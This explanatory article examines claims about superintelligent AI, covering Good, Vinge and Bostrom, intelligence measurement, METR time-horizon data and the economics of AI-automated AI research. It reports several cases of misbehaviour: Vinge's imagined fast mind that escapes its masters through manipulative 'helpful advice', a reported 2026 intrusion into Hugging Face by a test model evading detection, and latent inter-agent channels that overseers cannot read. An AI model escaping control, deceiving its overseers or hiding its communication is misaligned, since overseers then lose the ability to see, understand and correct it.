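# Communication between superintelligent AI systems, rapid growth in machine intelligence, and human oversight

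## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect such systems soon, and expect them to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude (each a factor of ten). They think the gap would be widest when many systems work together and exchange information far faster than people can speak or read, and that human supervision would then fail.

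That claim rests on four ideas: machine intelligence will grow very fast; machines exchange information much faster than people do; machines that communicate can do more together than any of them can alone; and human oversight cannot keep up. Any one of these could be false even if the other three are true. Machine intelligence might level off near the ability of a good human expert while the networks stay fast. A machine might quickly receive a great deal of information that it cannot use. Identical copies of one model may have little new information to exchange, since they learned the same things. And human oversight might keep up even if the other three ideas are true, because checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. A person can verify a solved Sudoku in a minute or two, no matter what solved it or how quickly.

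Humans could still lose oversight even if one of these ideas is wrong. A million systems of only human ability could overwhelm the people supervising them, and a company that never reads its logs has lost oversight of even ordinary software.

The claim is about future systems, but all the evidence comes from present ones. Experiments on today's models can show that a mechanism works, or that it has little effect at today's scale. Any conclusion about far more capable systems is a projection from those results and needs its own argument.

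### From Good's machine to Tegmark's cluster

The case for very fast growth goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations of this passage sometimes leave out the condition. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge included it (Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*), but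 the quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends just before it.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine's ability to design a better successor does not determine how long the next design takes. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. If every redesign is equally hard, the steps take a year, then six months, then three, and an endless series of them fits within two years. If every redesign is three times as hard as the last, the steps take one year, then one and a half, then two and a quarter, so progress slows down even though the machines keep getting faster. Good's argument does not establish which case holds. The question is still open, and a paper on the intelligence explosion addressed it in September 2026.

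Good had described the communication half of the claim three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He pointed out that machines able to communicate could "act as a single machine", whereas human committees rely on "the slow medium of speech". Geoffrey Hinton made a similar argument about bandwidth much later. Good wrote that with tight enough communication, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He saw no need to work out how the machines would communicate, since they would suggest the method themselves, and he did not ask whether people could follow what they said. If America and Russia each built a machine, he expected the two machines to decide at a summit conference to join into one.

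Good raised an objection to his own idea in a note to the same essay. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons, natural or artificial, might have problems of organisation that it could not overcome, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. Good preferred other explanations for why people are not cleverer than they are, but the worry applies directly to large groups of machines. He also guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and admitted that his expectations might be wrong.

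Vinge added the idea that human control would fail. He expected technology to produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. One of his routes was a large computer network that might, together with its users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity. He rejected the proposal to confine such a mind and use only its answers. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of your thought takes about 32 seconds of their time. Over some years of your time, he argued, you would surely find "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free.

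Speed only partly explains the prisoner's escape in this thought experiment. It gives the prisoner time to plan, but the masters still decide whether to act on the advice, and they can take a month over it. They lose because they cannot tell helpful advice from a trap. Vinge called fast thinking only "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, and he admitted it was hard to say what it would be like.

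The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and left open whether it ran on one computer or on "a number of interconnected computers". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces these three definitions.

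Bostrom's example of speed is a brain emulation, a working simulation of a human brain on a computer. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his passage about an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed, which reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. It could watch a friend's dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours. (A fall from one metre would seem to last about an hour and a quarter, which is still very slow.) The quality form is harder to define, and Bostrom described it by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals.

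The collective form bears most directly on the claim about communicating machines. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* explains that a collective does best on work that divides into parts, and that it improves either by adding members or by organising them better. In its example, someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Digital minds would have some advantages over human groups because people could copy them at will, copies could have the same goals, and some types might share memories.

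Human groups are the only large collectives available for comparison, and they give mixed evidence. Companies come closest to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, though he reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any human group today. In the comments on the reading-group summary, one reader claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation that keeps the scientific community from absorbing most of what it produces. Other readers asked to see the data. A working physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made, and that each of his own experiments on graphene had been harder than the one before. Nobody in the exchange could separate the two explanations. The difference matters for machines because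 faster communication might help them absorb more research but would not make the remaining discoveries any easier.

Bostrom also cautioned that, by this definition, a more collectively intelligent society is not necessarily a wiser one, where wisdom is roughly the ability to get the important things right (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*).

The most recent short version of the claim comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who works on AI. In September 2026, in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he gave a "massive cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all of humanity" as his example of superintelligence. This sets a higher bar than the usual definition, which compares a machine with the best individual humans. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that Bostrom had already taken "the combined intellectual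 capability of all of humanity" as a relevant unit of comparison. The choice of unit matters for oversight because laboratories, auditors and governments do the overseeing, with tools, and a system that outperforms any one expert does not necessarily outperform these institutions.

Tegmark added that the new part is how close people are to being outsmarted. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute disagreed in the same article, saying that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. She also doubted that most applications will need systems of many communicating agents, which companies have concentrated on.

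### What happens inside a model, and between models

Good could leave the machines to work out how to communicate. People now connect language models whose design is known to one another, and that design determines what the models can exchange.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It might take in "unlocked" as "un", "lock" and "ed". What the model does with these tokens depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. A large model has many billions of them. For example, in a single step with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the model computes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. If the second weight were +1, the result would be 4. Anyone who copies all the weights to another computer has an identical copy of the model, with the same skills, but the two copies don't share what each reads afterwards.

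The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In "river bank" and "savings bank", the token "bank" starts with the same list. A few layers later the two lists differ, because the model has mixed in information from the word before.

The mixing is a kind of lookup. At each layer, the model computes two more lists from every token's hidden state, a key and a value. It also computes a query for the token it is working on. It compares the query with each key to get a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and sums the values weighted by those shares. When the model processes "bank" in "the river bank", the shares might be 0.8 for "river" and 0.1 each for "the" and "bank", so most of the new information comes from "river". In these models,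 each token uses information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, and the model can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. For a letter of 1,000 tokens, a model with 50 layers stores 50,000 keys and 50,000 values, and it adds only 50 of each for the next token.

To write, the model uses its last hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, often just a fragment of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The KV cache keeps a record of the rest of the computation, but ordinarily only the copy of the model that made the cache uses it.

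Developers also train models to write out their reasoning in a text called the chain of thought before they answer. For example, a model asked how long it is from 9:50 to 11:15 might write that it is 10 minutes from 9:50 to 10:00 and 75 minutes from 10:00 to 11:15, for a total of 85 minutes. Each step becomes part of the input the model uses to write the next. People can also read the chain of thought, but it may not be a complete or accurate record of what the model computed.

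A model becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act. The program treats some of the model's output as commands, carries them out and adds the results to the model's text. It repeats this until the agent reaches its goal or gives up. An agent repairing software might open a file, change a line, run a test, read the error message and try again. Agents also send messages by command. If one agent writes "the fault is in the date format" to another, the program adds those words to the second agent's text, and the second model computes new hidden states from them.

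When AI agents communicate in text, the first must put what it has worked out into words before the second can use it. Researchers have built systems in which one model instead passes its hidden states or KV cache directly to another, which is called latent communication. This can carry more information than text, but a supervisor who opens the message sees only numbers.

### The three parts of human oversight

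Human oversight means people's ability to observe what an AI system does, understand it, and correct or stop it in time. Any one of these abilities can fail while the other two remain.

Observation fails when agents coordinate over a channel that nobody records. Even if the messages are in plain English and the off switch works, the people in charge have no reason to press it because they cannot see the messages. CBS News reported that AI agents had already acted in ways that appear designed to evade detection, citing the 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by a model that OpenAI was testing.

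A reviewer can have every message the agents exchanged and still not understand their work. For example, she might have the complete record of how a group of agents rewrote a bank's payment software, and the authority to reject the change, but be unable to tell whether the new code is sound. More time would help her up to a point, so the parts of oversight are not fully independent. But if the work is entirely beyond her, as it would be with Bostrom's quality superintelligence, she would understand little more after a month with the record.

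Human oversight also requires enough time to intervene. Suppose agents write clear messages, a log records every message, and any competent engineer could see from the log that the agents are about to delete the wrong database. If they finish in forty seconds and the engineer reads the log the next morning, she can see and understand everything they did, but she is too late to stop it.

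## What "orders of magnitude smarter" can mean

"Orders of magnitude smarter" is hard to interpret because intelligence has no agreed scale with equal steps or a true zero. A scale needs both before we can say that one thing is a thousand times another. Length has both, but Celsius has equal steps and an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

The intelligence quotient was originally a ratio. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) recounts that early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Psychologists have since dropped mental age, which never applied to adults. A modern IQ gives only a person's place in a population. Testers fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. On that curve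 about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or higher, and only some eight billion people are alive, so an IQ of 100,000 would not describe anyone's place in any population.

AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, have a similar problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability lacks even the equal steps of the Celsius scale. Going from 40% to 50% on a test might take a small fix while going from 90% to 100% takes a new ability, or the reverse. Rankings are mostly unaffected, so a model that beats another on nearly every test is probably better. But the scores don't show whether it is twice as good, or whether this year's improvement was larger than last year's.

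### A formal definition that nobody can calculate

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure, because they thought some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which can be a person, a program or anything else that acts, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. An environment μ, such as chess with a reward for winning, receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The set E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

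K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high one. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

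Suppose there were only two environments, one of 2 bits with a weight of 1/4 and one of 10 bits with a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that collects the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the 2-bit one scores about 0.001. An agent that collects half the reward in the 2-bit environment and nothing in the 10-bit one scores 0.125, which is 128 times as much. For the same reason, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a very basic program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

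The 128 comes mostly from the weights, so its validity depends heavily on whether they are right. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a foundation for the definition. The weights also depend on the reference computer. Switching to one that adds ten bits to an environment's description cuts that environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

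Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system. Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without printing anything. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs will stop. Researchers can approximate K and test agents on a sample of environments, but the ranking will depend on the approximation and the sample.

Even an exact score would give little support to claims that a machine could be orders of magnitude smarter than a person. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. Nobody knows what a person would score, but if it were 0.2, no machine could score more than five times as much. Thinking faster would not raise an agent's score, because the formula counts rewards and ignores how long the agent takes to choose.

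### Quantities that can differ by factors of ten

Some properties of a machine do have ratio scales, and processing speed is the usual example. Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second. The ratio of ten million is a poor guide to thinking speed because tens of billions of neurons work at the same time, and one processor cycle completes only a tiny step of a calculation. If a model writes 100 tokens a second on 2 GHz chips, each token takes 20 million cycles.

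Words per minute is a fairer comparison. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner roughly estimates from the pace of inner speech that humans think at about 100 tokens a minute. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would be 60 times as fast. The comparison is still crude, because people do much of their thinking without words and a model can write pages of reasoning that a person would skip.

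The number of copies can grow by larger factors, because a company can run as many as its chips allow. Aschenbrenner expects enough chips for the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. He also points out that a company could run fewer copies faster, for example by using only 1 million copies to go from about 5 to about 100 times human speed. If it started with 100 million copies, each would run 20 times faster but there would be 100 times fewer, so the total work would fall to a fifth.

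Models have also taken in far more text than any person. Someone who read for eight hours a day over fifty years, at 250 words a minute, would read about 2.2 billion words, while developers train large models on trillions. The difference in knowledge is less clear, because much of the text is repetitive and a model doesn't retain all of it.

Cost per task has fallen quickly too. According to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), a correct answer on a science exam that regularly stumps graduate students used to cost 30 cents and now costs 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

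On harder work, how AI compares with people depends on the budget. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speed gained, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI gave more improvement for the money than people did only below a certain budget, which ranged from nothing to $3,300 depending on the model. The human figure is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

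### Ten thousand fast copies

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model that works as well as a competent engineer, each at ten times human speed. In a year they supply 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 person-years of labour. Checking a million documents at an hour each takes about 500 person-years of work, which the copies would finish in under two days.

Other work is harder to divide among copies. If each step has to wait for the one before, only speed helps. At ten times human speed, a chain of steps that would take one person twenty years takes two, however many copies are running.

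The copies may also face a problem that none of them can solve. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts have a 99.995% chance of producing a solution. When p is zero, the chance is zero for any number of attempts. Identical copies will usually do worse than the formula predicts, because they had the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to recognise the correct answer among the 10,000 attempts.

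More copies and more speed increase n, the quantity of work. Bostrom's "quality superintelligence" would increase p, the chance of success, and would raise it above zero for problems that weaker minds have no chance of solving. Evidence that AI will increase n is not evidence that it will increase p. Aschenbrenner expects both a huge number of copies and AI systems that do AI research and produce successors about as much smarter than adults as adults are than schoolchildren.

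Quantity and quality are hard to separate in practice, because nobody can observe whether p is zero or one in a trillion. No hunter-gatherer could have designed a jet engine, but people with much the same brains did, after thousands of years of writing things down and teaching them. A hundred thousand person-years of labour a year might substitute for some of that time, if the copies can build on one another's results.

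### Task length

A count of person-years leaves out how hard a problem the workers can solve. METR grades the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and had models attempt the same ones. Each model tried each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

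METR's running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of about 270, or just over eight doublings, in three years.

The 270 is a ratio of human working times and does not directly measure intelligence. Equal ratios on this scale are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than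 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 fall in that easier range.

Long time horizons are also hard to measure precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those would take humans. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and software, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

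Success half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the graph covers only software work. The graph gives no reason to think that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly, let alone do most of what people do in 16 hours.

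In November 2026, METR published a new suite of much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is still doubling about every 3.6 months. However, few people have actually done the tasks in the new suite, and Faisal reports that METR had to estimate most of the human times.

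The result also depends on how the model is allowed to work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes without a written chain of thought, on a different set of tasks. The weights are the same as in METR's test, so much of a long horizon seems to come from writing out intermediate steps, using tools and trying again.

Time horizons are much shorter on real work tasks. At 80% success, Naam finds horizons of about 9 minutes for tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible. Projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. The tasks also differ in ways that METR acknowledges and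 Witkin lists in *Against the METR graph*. Software can score every METR task automatically, no task involves other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) supports the trend more strongly. It reports that between March and October, OpenAI's agents went from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This is fast progress, but from a much lower starting point than the benchmark suggests.

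### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tasks than METR's suite. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks by estimating how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, choosing estimates that together predict the scores. This lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

The calculation determines the differences between models' scores but not the zero point, which Epoch has to choose. Ratios between scores are therefore meaningless. A model at 150 looks 1.2 times as capable as one at 125, but if 100 is subtracted from every score, the models are at 50 and 25 and the first looks twice as capable, even though the predictions stay the same.

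Naam cites a rule of thumb for converting points into task length, in which five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch measures growth of about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By the rule of thumb, those rates mean a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's own figures. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both measures rely on well-defined tasks with checkable answers.

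### Limits on what more intelligence can do

Some sceptics doubt that raising intelligence by orders of magnitude is a coherent goal. One of them, the AI researcher François Chollet, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is situational, because a mind works through a particular body, in a particular environment, and with a culture that supplies most of its problems and methods. He argued that a better brain in the same situation soon runs into limits outside itself, and pointed out that most people with exceptionally high IQs lead unexceptional lives.

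This is a strong argument against a solitary genius machine. It is weaker against current AI systems, which people train on much of civilisation's writing and connect to software, databases and each other. Those systems have a situation too, and companies are expanding it quickly. Chollet's point still implies that you can't judge a system's power by its internal ability alone.

Any mind faces limits from outside itself. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, although a better scientist might need fewer trials. Missing data can be just as limiting, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* discusses this problem in prediction and the choice of treatments. For example, a hospital's records show how each patient did on the treatment they got, but not how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. Cleverer analysis can only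 fill that gap with assumptions.

In chaotic systems, large improvements in measurement produce only small improvements in prediction. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If you make the starting measurements a thousand times more precise, the errors need about ten more doublings to grow back to the same size, which extends the forecast by about 20 days. A superintelligence might build better instruments and use them better, but each further thousandfold gain in precision would still add only about 20 days.

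Uneven ability is a more immediate problem for anyone who wants a single number, because an average depends mostly on which tasks you choose to include. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that the best entry, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a November model that solves extremely hard problems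 but struggles to work out what its user wanted.

The best reply to the sceptics is that machines already far surpass people in some narrow fields, of which arithmetic is the oldest. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games, improved by playing against itself, and found strong moves that Aschenbrenner thinks no human would have come up with. In chess, the gap can be measured with Elo ratings, which convert a difference in points into an expected score, but these ratings apply only to chess. So the best human level is not a natural ceiling, at least in these fields, and a machine can pass it by playing better as well as faster.

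Go is an unusually favourable case, however. The rules never change, a practice game uses almost no resources, and every game ends with a clear winner. Mathematics has some of the same advantages, because software such as Lean can check a formal proof line by line. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a major result. If the result holds up, it would be a case of p rising above zero on a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859. METR's staff had no automatic check like Lean for the evaluations that models designed for them, and had to judge each one themselves.

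## How AI research done by AI could speed the growth

AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI systems. They write code, run experiments and check whether a change to the training process helped. If the result is a better model, the company can use it in the next round of research, so it gains research labour without hiring anyone. People often call this loop recursive self-improvement. Two researchers at METR (2026) found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only when the feedback produces faster-than-exponential growth or needs no people. The growth of machine intelligence depends on how strong the feedback is.

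Feedback of this kind is common in technology. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI differs in how much of the work it could take over. They focus on software because a company can run improved software on its existing chips almost immediately, while better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

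### Returns to research

Better AI supplies more research labour, which can produce still better AI, but each further improvement is harder to find. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. "Capability" here usually means efficiency, so software that reaches the same performance with half the computation counts as one doubling. Efficiency can be said to double because, unlike intelligence, it is measured on a scale with a true zero and equal steps.

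With a given r, one doubling of capability requires the total research effort so far to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). That is about 1.6 for r = 1.5 and 2.7 for r = 0.7. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. If AI does all the research, and its labour grows in proportion to its capability, twice as much labour is available for that work. Time is work divided by labour, so each doubling takes

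2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is about 0.79 for r = 1.5 and 1.35 for r = 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take:

| r | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 3 weeks |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 7 years |

Progress speeds up when r is above 1, because the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, while below 1 capability keeps growing but ever more slowly. At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 29 months, which is impossible in practice. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

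The calculation assumes that AI research is fully automated, because the number of human researchers does not double when software capability does. It also assumes that research labour grows in proportion to capability. This is reasonable when an improvement halves the cost of running a model, since the company can then run twice as many copies. When an improvement makes the model smarter instead, nobody knows how many extra researchers it is worth, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable". The calculation also holds the amount of hardware fixed, keeps r constant, and assumes that a shortage of chips or data never delays the research.

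### The September 2026 estimate

Chan and colleagues make the fullest recent case that r could be above 1. The paper has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity.

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else held the research back, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

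The value r is the ratio λ/β, where λ describes how much the rate of discovery rises with more research labour and β describes how quickly discoveries become harder. With full automation, the pace of progress is proportional to capability raised to the power λ − β. The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of capability multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software alone improves training efficiency, nine doublings take 17 months and raise the pace more than tenfold.

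The formula 2^(1/r − 1) assumes λ = 1, meaning that twice the labour makes discoveries twice as fast. A λ of 1.40 is more generous, since it means that twice the labour makes discoveries about 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues warn that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. With the same r of 1.39 but λ = 1, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the conclusion does not depend much on λ as long as r is right.

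The value of r is much less certain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would fade.

The estimates could also be wrong in either direction. Companies rapidly expanded their computing power during the period the data cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from more chips. In that case r would be lower with fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, and including them might raise r. Economists have tested the underlying equations on growth of a few per cent a year, and the equations may not hold at the rates of an intelligence explosion.

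Chan and colleagues also estimate how much labour automating AI research would add. OpenAI alone can generate around ten trillion tokens a day. Models working on AI research tasks for up to eight hours used about 500,000 tokens on average, so OpenAI's daily output would correspond to some 20 million researcher-days. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they estimate a workforce equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. This assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and that 500,000 tokens would be enough for a full day's work, which today's models often fail to complete.

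The tenfold calculation starts from today's pace and does not account for millions of automated researchers joining the work. If they joined over a few months, the first doublings could come sooner, but most of them might have little to do without chips for their experiments.

### Computing power and other bottlenecks

Testing an idea about training usually requires training a model, which takes computing power. If a million automated researchers shared the chips that now serve a thousand people, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as each person has now. Whether that would stop the feedback loop depends on how large an experiment must be to be informative.

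Suppose a company can do one full-size training run each quarter with all its chips, and an experiment must be at least 1% of that size to be useful. The company can do 100 useful experiments a quarter instead of the full run, no matter how many researchers it has. More efficient software reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a more capable model in the full-size run, so experiments must grow to stay useful and the limit remains 100. If small experiments instead remain informative as the full-size models improve, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number the company can do.

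According to Chan and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that the limited data suggest software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that bottlenecks will slow progress but expect workarounds. They point out that better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient. This answers Whitfill and Wu only if useful experiments can stay small as the largest training runs grow.

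Chan and colleagues leave open how much small experiments can show about large models. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and might learn to do it better, but small experiments may reveal little about methods that only work at the largest scale. AI companies hold the records that could settle the question.

Tasks that AI cannot do also limit the speedup. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast, and no faster until AI took over some of that 10%. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which sufficiently rapid automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this limit, but they have no data on which tasks will stay difficult.

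Training runs also take time, and some of the largest currently take three months or more. If every generation needed a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, even if the research in between took no time. A company could avoid part of the delay by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding ways to train faster.

Training data is easier to obtain in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Much AI research has the same advantage because an agent can quickly test whether a change helped, while biology often requires slower and noisier experiments. AI could therefore improve very quickly at AI research and much less at other work,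 a possibility that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes in its models.

Some early results suggest that AI finds the easier improvements first. In the contest METR used to compare the cost of human and AI research, 82 successive improvements had made a small language model train 33 times faster. METR started the AI agents from this highly optimised version, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. If so, AI could speed up research for a while by using up the easy ideas, and progress could then slow until a better model could find harder ones.

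### The strength of the loop today

The formula for r applies to a world in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how close AI progress is today to self-sustaining acceleration, in which it speeds up without more people, chips or other outside resources.

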